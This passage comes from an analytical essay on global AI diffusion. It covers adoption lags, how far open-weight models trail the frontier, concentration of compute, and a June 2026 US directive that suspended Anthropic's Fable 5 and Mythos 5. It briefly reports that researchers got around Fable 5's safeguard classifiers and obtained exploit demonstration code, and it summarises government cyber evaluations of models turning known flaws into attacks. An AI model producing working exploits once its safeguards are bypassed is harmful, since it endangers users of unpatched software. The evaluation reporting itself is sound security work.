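It is also unclear whether the gap in use is still widening. Cars have the lowest intensity in the table, and computers and the internet, which came later, both rank higher. Comin and Mestieri considered whether the gap jumped around 1860 and then stayed about the same, but a steady decline in intensity fitted their data slightly better. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' levels of use of any one technology converged by about 4 per cent a year, which would halve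 a gap in roughly 17 years. The gap could still grow from one technology to the next if followers start further behind with each new one.

The newest estimates seem more hopeful. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo repeated the analysis with six more technologies, including three generations of mobile network, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, written for the World Intellectual Property Organization. 4G, the newest, had an average lag of two years. They also estimated that developing countries used 4G 35 per cent more intensively than rich ones, and concluded that poor countries had leapfrogged older networks by going straight to mobile.

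For the mobile networks, however, they counted people living within range of a signal. This roughly measures access but is a poor measure of adoption, since someone can live under a 4G mast for years without owning a phone. They estimate that the average country is at about 43 per cent of the rich-country level for mobile phones and 44 per cent for the internet, no better than before.

Fink and colleagues also give electric cars an average lag of 37 years, counting from a 1973 General Motors prototype. For much of that time, almost nobody anywhere could buy a good electric car. Lags measured from invention include the years before a technology was ready for general use, so they overstate how long followers trailed the leader. The same problem would affect AI, since someone would have to decide which of the many systems built since the 1950s counted as the invention.

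Even the short lags of recent decades would be long in a singularity. When output doubles every 15 years, a country that follows the leader's path six years late, the internet's average lag, has an economy about a quarter smaller than the leader's. If output doubled every year, the same lag would make the leader's economy 64 times as large as the follower's. If it doubled every month, the lag would have to shrink to about 12 days to keep the gap at a quarter. Lags have fallen about twentyfold since the spindle, but they would have to fall another 180-fold in a very short time.

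### Slow diffusion, and whether AI could speed it up

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that output would grow nearly this fast. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from changes in how people and firms work. A company can have an excellent model long before anyone has a reliable product to sell, and the staff of a hospital that buys the product can then take a long time to learn when to trust it.

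Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is the electric motor. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one big motor gained little. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory, a change that took about forty years to become common. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take even longer where mistakes can hurt people. They describe a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in real hospitals.

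The Council of Economic Advisers notes that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from investments that firms had made in the 1970s and 1980s. Fink and colleagues write that even a plainly better technology may spread slowly, because people have to learn new skills and businesses have to reorganise.

Slow diffusion, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect, would hold back the leading country as well as its followers and keep the gap between them small. A sudden split between countries is therefore fairly unlikely on their view. Countries could still drift apart slowly, as they did in the twentieth century because technology spread slowly and only partially.

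AI can spread faster than earlier technologies because it uses networks that already exist. Telephones needed new lines, and cars needed roads and petrol stations. An AI system reaches anyone who already has a phone and a connection on the day its developer releases it, and people have taken up chatbots very quickly. But the networks don't reach everyone. In an earlier study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology faster if they had already adopted its predecessors, and also if they had more education and were more open to trade. If that pattern holds, AI would arrive almost at once in places with good connections and much later among the quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific who are offline.

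Networks also only help a technology reach poor countries, which now lose more from how little it is used after it arrives. UNDP gives the example of One Laptop per Child, a charity project that sent cheap computers to schools in poor countries. Many children hardly used the laptops because they lacked trained teachers, lessons in local languages or reliable internet.

A more ambitious reply is that AI could do part of the work of adoption itself. No earlier technology could do much of this, but an AI system can teach people to use it in their own language, write the software that connects it to a firm's old records, and suggest how to rearrange the work. The bookkeeper in Lima who needed a year to get her clients off paper might photograph their receipts and have the AI sort them in a week. Children with an AI tutor might not need so many trained teachers. If this help worked well, it would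 do the most good where skills are scarcest, and the gap in intensity of use might close.

How much AI could speed up adoption depends on why adoption is slow. AI should be good at removing delays that come from a lack of skill or information. It can do much less about a regulator who wants two years of safety data, a court that has not decided who pays for mistakes, or an owner who doesn't want to change. It could not rearrange a factory without people or robots to move the machines. The electric motor's forty-year adoption involved nearly all these kinds of delay, and nobody knows how many of those years better advice would have saved.

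A reluctant firm may not control the pace of change either. The bookkeeper's clients could buy from an AI company abroad, and the change would then reach Lima even if no local firm adopted AI. That is closer to Hanson's description of how improvements spread before people could share information, when the groups that had them displaced the groups that didn't. It could happen much faster than the historical lags suggest, at least for services that people can buy online.

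## How far followers trail the AI frontier, and who has the compute

If those clients buy the best AI system on sale, their money will probably go to an American company. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that American developers have made every model that has topped its Capabilities Index since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over the same period, with a range of four to 14 months.

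The lead has changed often within the United States. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, at a little over three months. The lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

Epoch's seventeen changes overstate how open the race is, because they include cases where a company's new model beat its own previous one. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released seven weeks earlier. Some gaps are also too small to mean much. GPT-5.2 scored 0.3 points more than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but Epoch's margin of error on each score was several points. Still, a few American companies have stayed within weeks or months of one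 another. If they kept this up through a takeoff of a year and a half, roughly the length that Chan and colleagues' estimate implies, several of them would go through it together, though all in the United States.

### Lags of four to eight months

For everyone else, the most useful measure is how far the best closed models lead the best open-weight ones, which they can run without permission. Epoch AI measured this lag across its whole index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking skills. Its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers another Chinese model in four. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer results.

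| Measured by | Date (2026) | Tests | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Many public tests | The best on each day | 4 |
| CAISI | May | Five fields, some unpublished tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI | July | Four fields, some unpublished tests | GLM-5.2 | 6 overall, 4 on hacking |
| AISI | July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | September | Furniture assembly, from photos | Several | 7 |
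| Epoch AI | October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The lowest figure depends on a lenient rule. For each day from January to late May, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better than that model. The open model counted as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of random resamples of the test scores, so it could pass even if it was probably a little worse.

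This explains a mismatch in Epoch's figures. The best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so a four-month lag should equal a gap of about 5 points, but Epoch measured the gap directly at 8. Under a stricter rule, which required the open model's estimated score to be higher outright, the lag grew to six months, or about 7.5 points. Six months is the better estimate of how far behind open models were, because four months is roughly the lag at which the tests can no longer distinguish them from the leading models.

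The same lag can be expressed as the length of task an AI system can finish, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, which is near the recent pace, a model four months behind the leader can finish tasks half as long, and one eight months behind can finish tasks a quarter as long.

CAISI's method shows what eight months means on a single task. It treats AI models as students who sit the same exam:

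chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together, then converts ability to a scale on which each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model completes half the time, and about 43 per cent of the time on one that DeepSeek's model completes 5 per cent of the time.

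DeepSeek's own results put its model only about two months behind. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. The model nearly matched GPT-5.5 on published mathematics problems, but it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and Epoch suspects that open-weight developers do this more aggressively.

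*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often rent open models from outside companies that may serve them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek's model on cloud servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of the company's published scores. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American AI to lead, so its results should be treated with some caution, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

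Followers may also lag further behind on longer tasks. On 70 short hacking problems, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. It then tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, getting about as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it used only a few such networks. If the pattern is real, it matters because automating research would involve long chains of steps.

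The evidence is mixed on whether open models are catching up. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap has since narrowed on its tests. Epoch's estimate of the lag grew from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The October 2026 figure for hacking is higher than most of AISI's range, but it comes from different tests.

### What the lags leave out

All these figures measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now, which may differ from how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. In June 2026, for example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another combined index, level with an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already had 60. A sudden jump by the leader immediately widens the capability gap, but the measured lag grows only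 as months pass without anyone catching up.

CAISI's tests of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, show how large such a jump can be. GLM-5.2 came out two months later but scored 21 per cent, against Mythos Preview's 57, at turning known flaws in a browser engine into working attacks, and 42 against 80 on PortBench. The two models were almost level on three sets of mathematics problems because both got nearly everything right.

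Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. It beat GLM-5.2, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still places it significantly below the newest frontier models. By then the leading American models averaged 76 per cent on the browser test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The biggest omission is models that nobody outside the developer can test. Epoch includes only models with enough public results, and it warns that leading companies sometimes hold back their best systems for safety or commercial reasons. If the leader waits three months to release a finished model and a follower releases its models immediately, a public lag of four months means an actual lag of seven. Followers may hold models back too, so the actual lag is longer than the public one only if the leader waits longer. METR's results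 for Anthropic's unreleased models suggest that the company's internal lead has been growing.

Holding models back could also slow followers. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weakness may be related to distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. A follower that relies on distillation but can't query the leader's newest model would have to discover for itself what it used to learn from the leader's models.

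If progress sped up tenfold, even an unchanged lag of four months would be worth about 50 points on Epoch's index. The whole distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, which took just over three years, was about 33 points. (The index might well stop working long before then.)

### Where the chips are

Catching up to the AI frontier takes less compute than leading it. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about a seventh of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, and CAISI found the two models roughly equal. Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, and neither number includes failed experiments. If the ratio is roughly right, a developer with far fewer chips can reach last year's frontier once another developer has shown how.

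Most countries could not do even that. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) mapped the AI chips that customers could rent from the largest cloud companies and sorted countries into three groups. The "Compute North" hosts chips powerful enough to train advanced models, the "Compute South" hosts weaker chips better suited to running models than training them, and the "Compute Desert" hosts none. The map leaves out data centres that AI developers build for themselves. Including them would probably make the distribution look even more concentrated.

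In a newer count, published by The New York Times in June 2025, Oxford researchers found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of those that other organisations could use. A country can therefore host chips without controlling them. An American-owned data centre in São Paulo may give Brazilian customers faster service and Brazil some legal power over what happens there, but the owner still decides what to install and who can rent it.

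The amount of money involved makes the pattern hard to change. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, the planned investment of the largest American cloud and AI companies exceeds the annual output of many countries. A small country could spend its whole national income on data centres and still have fewer chips than one of these companies.

Running a model takes much less hardware than training it, but the best open-weight models are far too large for an ordinary computer. CAISI rented some of Nvidia's most powerful data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2. Someone with only a good gaming computer must use a smaller model, which lags further behind. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for consumer hardware trailed the frontier by a year or less. At the pace assumed above, task length doubles three times a year, so a home system a year behind might handle tasks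 an eighth as long as the leading model can.

### How many agents, and how good

A person who can afford one AI system for an hour has access to AI, but far less than a company that can run ten thousand systems all year. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp and colleagues, 2025) discusses this difference for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf. People can be unequal in whether they have agents, how good those agents are and how many they can run. The paper argues that this inequality goes further than earlier digital divides because agents act for their owners and compete directly with other people's agents. For example, a tenant's agent might have to negotiate with a landlord's, and the better agent could win every time.

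AISI's price comparisons show the trade-off between the quality of a model and the number of attempts a budget buys. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. So $850 would buy 10 attempts with Opus 4.6, 18 with GLM-5.2 or more than 700 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Many cheap attempts can sometimes make up for a weaker model. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, and the user can recognise a success, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

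1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a weaker model has a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt, a hundred independent attempts give it a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This works for finding a bug or proving a theorem, where one good answer is enough and someone can check it. If the model has no chance of success, more attempts won't help, and on the longest tasks a weaker model's chance may be close to zero. Repetition also does little for a negotiation or a court case, where there is only one attempt.

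Money helps most when it buys both better AI agents and more of them. A rich company can run thousands of copies of the best model, while a poor one has to choose between a few good agents and many weak ones. Dividing people only into those with AI and those without it would miss most of these differences.

### Whether AI becomes cheap for everyone

Ray Kurzweil has long argued that such inequalities are temporary. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he wrote that only the rich can afford a new technology at first, when it doesn't work very well, but that it costs little by the time it works well and eventually costs almost nothing. He gave mobile phones as an example. He put the delay between early and late adoption at about a decade and expected it to shrink to two or three years within twenty years.

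The price of a fixed level of AI capability has fallen at least as fast as he predicted. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software fell by a factor of five to ten a year. AISI's figures from 2026 show a similar or steeper fall. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, while GLM-5.2, which matched it four months later, cost $6.12. In the same kind of comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 five months later.

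CAISI found a smaller price difference when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of the seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. Part of the price fall that AISI found may therefore come from comparing a small or efficient model with a company's flagship.

However, the best systems have become more expensive to use on hard problems. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the recent progress on advanced tests came from models that cost more to run. These models write long chains of reasoning, and the user pays for every token. If the price per token falls to a fifth but the model uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

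Both trends can continue together, and which one matters depends on what people want AI for. The bookkeeper's clients need accounts that are good enough. Once a system can produce them, it gets cheaper every year, and the clients lose nothing if a bank in London has a better one. Kurzweil's argument works well for them but badly where people compete, because last year's system loses to this year's even if the older one is free. For example, a small company that defends its network with an old model may face attackers with a new one.

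Attackers gain from falling prices as well. Epoch found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. A criminal group could easily pay that, though it is around a year's income for an average person in the poorest countries. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. A shorter lag spreads the benefits sooner but gives defenders less warning.

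The World Bank notes that many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone, so even a free chatbot app would not reach everyone who has a phone.

### The World Bank's case for adapting AI

The World Bank accepts that only a few economies can build the most advanced chips, data centres and models, but it thinks this matters less than it seems. Adopting and adapting an existing model costs far less than building one. Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* quotes the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, on developing economies: "They do not need large models or big data centers to reap its benefits".

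The bank recommends that countries adopt AI first, then adapt it, and try to advance the frontier only later, if at all. It warns that importing tools is not enough, because developers train their models mostly on text in a few languages. A farm advisory service in the Andes, for example, could take an open-weight model, train it further on local crops and Quechua, and answer questions by voice over an ordinary phone. People in many countries could do this kind of work. AI-related activity on GitHub, where programmers share code, is only slightly lower in middle-income countries than in rich ones.

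The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) claims that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly improve power, connectivity, skills and institutions. If this refers to income, and a century of normal growth means 2 per cent a year, these economies would have to grow about sevenfold in ten years, or about 22 per cent a year. China grew at about 10 per cent a year during its fastest decades. The claim is easier to believe for particular services, such as tuberculosis screening where radiologists are scarce. But the bank itself expects much smaller productivity gains in developing economies than in advanced ones if countries' exposure to AI and use of it stay as they are.

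The argument also depends on someone continuing to publish good models. The World Bank reports that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020, and it warns that today's favourable conditions may not last. It also wants countries to avoid depending on a single supplier. An open-weight model offers some protection because nobody can take back a copy a country has downloaded, but the copy doesn't improve by itself. If new open releases stopped and the frontier kept moving at its recent pace, the Andean farm service would fall another 15 points behind on Epoch's index every year.

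## Cases in which companies and governments granted or withdrew access

A closed model runs on computers that its owner controls, so the owner can turn it off for every customer at once. Anthropic did this with its two newest models on 12 June 2026, after the US government ordered the company to stop foreigners from using them.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier as the same system with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 was for general users, and smaller AI systems called classifiers checked its exchanges for misuse. When a classifier blocked a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to selected partners who would use it to defend computer systems.

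The US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those on the company's own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. American export law can treat giving a foreigner in the United States access to a controlled technology as an export (a "deemed export").

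Anthropic couldn't comply by cutting off only foreign users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An internet address or a bank card may show where a customer is, but not their nationality. The company therefore shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, and kept its other models available. This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

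The letter gave no details of the government's security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and, for one of them, wrote code showing how an attacker could use it. In Anthropic's own tests, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. If the tests were sound, the order kept foreigners from using an American model while they could still get the same help from Kimi K2.7, which is made by the Chinese company Moonshot.

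Anthropic argued that a single narrow bypass of its safeguards did not justify withdrawing a product it had released to hundreds of millions of people. Nobody yet knows how to build safeguards that users can't get around, so it thought applying the same standard to every developer would stop all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

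The company had an obvious interest in making these claims, and it ran the comparison itself. The government also had more reason to worry about Mythos 5 than about Fable 5, since CAISI's tests of the earlier Mythos Preview showed how far ahead such a model could be at turning known flaws into attacks. But the Amazon report concerned Fable 5 and, according to Anthropic, revealed none of those stronger abilities.

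Politics may have influenced the order. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) describes months of conflict that began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had worked briefly in the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. OpenAI soon came under pressure to limit a release too, so a grudge against Anthropic can't be the whole explanation. Whatever the motive, people abroad lost access because of a dispute inside the United States.

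### Who got access back, and on what terms

American organizations regained access first. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all of them American. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

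The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the department's letter as saying that a licence was no longer required, even for deemed exports. Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

Foreign users waited no longer than Americans for Fable 5. But when the legal ban on foreign access ended, foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5, the strongest version, which in practice remained available only to Americans. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government about giving foreign partners access. In August, a press release by Payward, the parent company of the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, still described its access to Mythos 5 as the result of a government decision about US organisations.

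Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the controls were lifted on the condition that Anthropic look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments. Anthropic also promised to show important new models to the government before releasing them widely, and it trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which is a small inconvenience for users everywhere.

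The episode shows that the US government can cut foreigners off from a frontier model within hours and without a new law. Davidson thought a country must block diffusion to outgrow the rest of the world, and this was a small attempt to do so. It covered only one company's newest models and lasted less than three weeks. Foreigners could still use Opus 4.8 and everything Anthropic's competitors sold.

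The attempt was also clumsy, because it hurt American customers as much as foreign ones. That gave the government a reason to settle quickly, but the same reason may not apply next time. Greenberg Traurig advises businesses to identify which of their users are foreign nationals and whether any of their software passes requests to a controlled model. If developers and their customers learn to do this reliably, a future order could leave Americans connected and shut out everyone else. The partial return of Mythos 5 already worked this way, since Anthropic knew which organisations it was serving.

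### Models that only some people could use at first

Developers were already restricting access to their best systems before the government intervened. In early April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. It did not intend to release the model publicly, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. On 2 June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, based in more than 15 countries. They reportedly included NATO and Samsung, according to 9to5Mac's *Project Glasswing is growing ahead of Mythos-class model releases* (2026).

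OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 26 June it said it would give government-approved partners a preview and release the model more widely in the following weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't quite the process the company thought best.

Google began releasing its Gemini 4 Argon model in much the same way on 30 September. The first outside users came through Fairwind, a security programme that vets organisations and admits only approved teams. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that members may not share or resell their access. Two weeks later, Google opened the model to paying customers worldwide.

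| Model | First outside users | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, April 2026 | About 150 more after two months; no plan for a general release |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A small number of partners, 9 June; after the shutdown, over 100 American organisations | Foreign partners still waiting on 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 | Partners approved by the US government, late June | Wider release due within weeks |
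| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted security partners, 30 September | Paying customers worldwide after two weeks |

Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos Preview, reached general users about two months after the first Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview. The wait for Argon was shorter, but according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*, people who use Gemini without paying still couldn't choose Argon when the paid release began.

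The companies' own staff had these systems earlier. Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* reports that thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when the company announced it. They were therefore at least two weeks ahead of paying customers, and presumably more, because they had already put the model to work. Google used that time to make its own computers more efficient. It said a team of Argon agents had found ways to free more than 300 tebibytes (about 330 trillion bytes) of memory in its data centres, although it has an interest in making Argon sound useful. This is a small version of the feedback loop that could let a leading company move further ahead.

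The June directive would have disrupted this stage too. Foreign researchers at Anthropic lost the right to use the company's newest models in their work. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, predicted that Chinese-born researchers at American companies would respond by returning to China. If many did, they would take with them some of the knowledge that the order was meant to keep in the United States.

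A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can offer the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before they give them to trusted partners. Access is therefore likely to go first to developers' own staff, then to government officials, vetted organisations, paying customers, and finally everyone else.

A 30-day delay in access matters little at the present pace of AI progress. If the length of task that AI can finish doubles every four months, a customer who gets each model 30 days late is limited to tasks about 16 per cent shorter than the newest model can finish. At ten times that pace, task length would double every 12 days, and the same delay would limit the customer to tasks less than a fifth as long as those the newest model can finish.

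AI could shorten the delay by speeding up the testing, but officials would still have to decide what risk to accept and which foreign organisations to trust. In June it took two weeks of talks with senior officials to restore even part of the access they had removed in an afternoon.

### Chips

Export controls on chips work more slowly. They can stop a country from buying new ones, but the chips already in its data centres keep running.

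The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could have bought advanced chips almost freely, adversaries could not have bought them, and most other countries, including India, Brazil and Poland, would have faced import limits. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply with it. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a fairly powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds.

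Six months later his administration barred Britons from using Fable 5. Ball found it absurd that a government willing to export advanced chips to China would keep its best models from Britain. The policies are easier to reconcile if officials saw the chips as trade and Fable 5 as an immediate danger, but they suggest that being an ally does not guarantee better treatment.

Chip controls that limited China's access to hardware have probably helped some other countries. The political scientist Zenobia Chan, in *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy*, argues that the controls gave Chinese developers stronger reasons to make efficient models, lower their prices and publish the weights for others to adapt. She adds that American companies publish weights too, and that Chinese developers might have done so without the controls to win customers. If she is right, the controls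 improved access to AI in places like Indonesia and Vietnam.

### Published weights and promises to everyone

Nobody could have done to a model with published weights what Anthropic did to Fable 5. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, pointed out that earlier attempts to restrict software exports had mostly failed, including American limits on strong encryption in the 1990s. The comparison fits open-weight models well but Fable 5 badly, because programmers abroad could copy or rewrite encryption software, while users of Fable 5 received only its answers.

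Open-weight models limit what a country loses when an American company or official cuts off its access to closed models. If the country has the hardware to run open-weight models, it would be set back by months, judging by how far they have recently trailed the best closed ones. A government could still stop its companies from publishing new open-weight models.

Some company leaders promise people much more than access to last year's model. In his essay *The Future Is for Everyone*, Meta founder Mark Zuckerberg describes a future in which each person has their own powerful AI system. He argues that this would help individuals and keep companies and governments from gathering too much power.

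Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore replied in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. They recall that in 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised access to Facebook in poor countries in similar terms, and they think Facebook was the main beneficiary. In Myanmar, UN investigators documented the platform's role in spreading hate speech. Trajano and Luyt say that a company that expands quickly without good moderation can make existing dangers worse, but they don't claim that cheap access caused the harm in Myanmar.

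The objection about power is harder to answer. If Meta supplies everyone's personal AI, each user can do more, but Meta gains power over all of them. It would decide what the systems refuse to do, what they cost, and which languages they handle well. A person in Laos could have access to superintelligence and still depend entirely on a company in California for it.

The June case shows that a government could force Zuckerberg to break his promise even if he means it. Anthropic wanted people around the world to have Fable 5, but had to withdraw it three days after release because its government ordered it to. A company can promise only that it won't withdraw a model by choice, since it can't promise to disobey the law. Publishing the weights would make the promise much more credible, but would also give the model to anyone who wanted to misuse it.

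### Security, and the cost to people left out

The case for restricting models like Mythos is fairly strong. Attackers and defenders use the same skills, and an attacker needs only one flaw that nobody has fixed. By June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models this capable within six to 12 months, and some might release theirs without safeguards. A head start for defenders could therefore prevent real damage.

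People outside the programme can share in that benefit. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and it estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When a company like Microsoft repairs a flaw, a clinic in Kenya that uses its software becomes safer without access to Mythos. But the repair doesn't protect a records system that a local programmer wrote for the clinic. A clinic that installs updates late may even be less safe for a while, because AI can turn a published fix into an attack, as Epoch AI found.

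Glasswing's 200 members were also very few compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic thinks will probably need the best tools. Even if only 100,000 needed them, Glasswing had reached 0.2 per cent of that group.

The European Union was among those still asking for Mythos Preview on 1 July, nearly three months after the first partners got it. It had an OpenAI security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off models a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI. Europe has firms that the American AI industry can't easily replace, which on Hanson's view should give it some protection. But in late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply chain for AI, without first getting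 Mythos Preview.

Outsiders lose much less when a company restricts dangerous tasks than when it restricts people. By November Anthropic had newer versions of both models, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports their scores on a test of scientific research. The public version scored 74.6 per cent and the restricted one 75.3, so the safeguards took very little away from most scientists. Security teams and biologists who need the blocked abilities can apply for them. This is fairer than a rule based on nationality, though a small laboratory in Malawi might find it harder than one in Boston to prove that it can be trusted.

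By this standard, the directive was a poor way to reduce the risk. It shut out a Kenyan accountant who had no interest in hacking, and it would have let an American criminal continue if Anthropic had been able to distinguish users by nationality. The new classifier dealt directly with the method in the Amazon report, and the government restored everyone's access once Anthropic had the classifier.

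We can't tell from these cases what a government would do in a takeoff. They all come from one country in one year, most concern computer security, and officials reversed their strictest decision within three weeks. Officials might be less willing to reverse such a decision if AI were giving the leading country a large military advantage. On the day the controls ended, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, which the United States does not sell. On the other hand, each week of lost sales would cost more in a faster takeoff, and customers might switch permanently to a Chinese supplier.

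Countries that can't build frontier models can still prepare for either outcome. Zenobia Chan recommends that South-east Asian governments keep more than one supplier and make sure they can move their data and software between them. A tax office that had done this could have replaced Fable 5 over a weekend. If every leading developer stopped serving its country, the office would need a good open-weight model and somewhere to run it.

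## Usage records and surveys of who uses AI now

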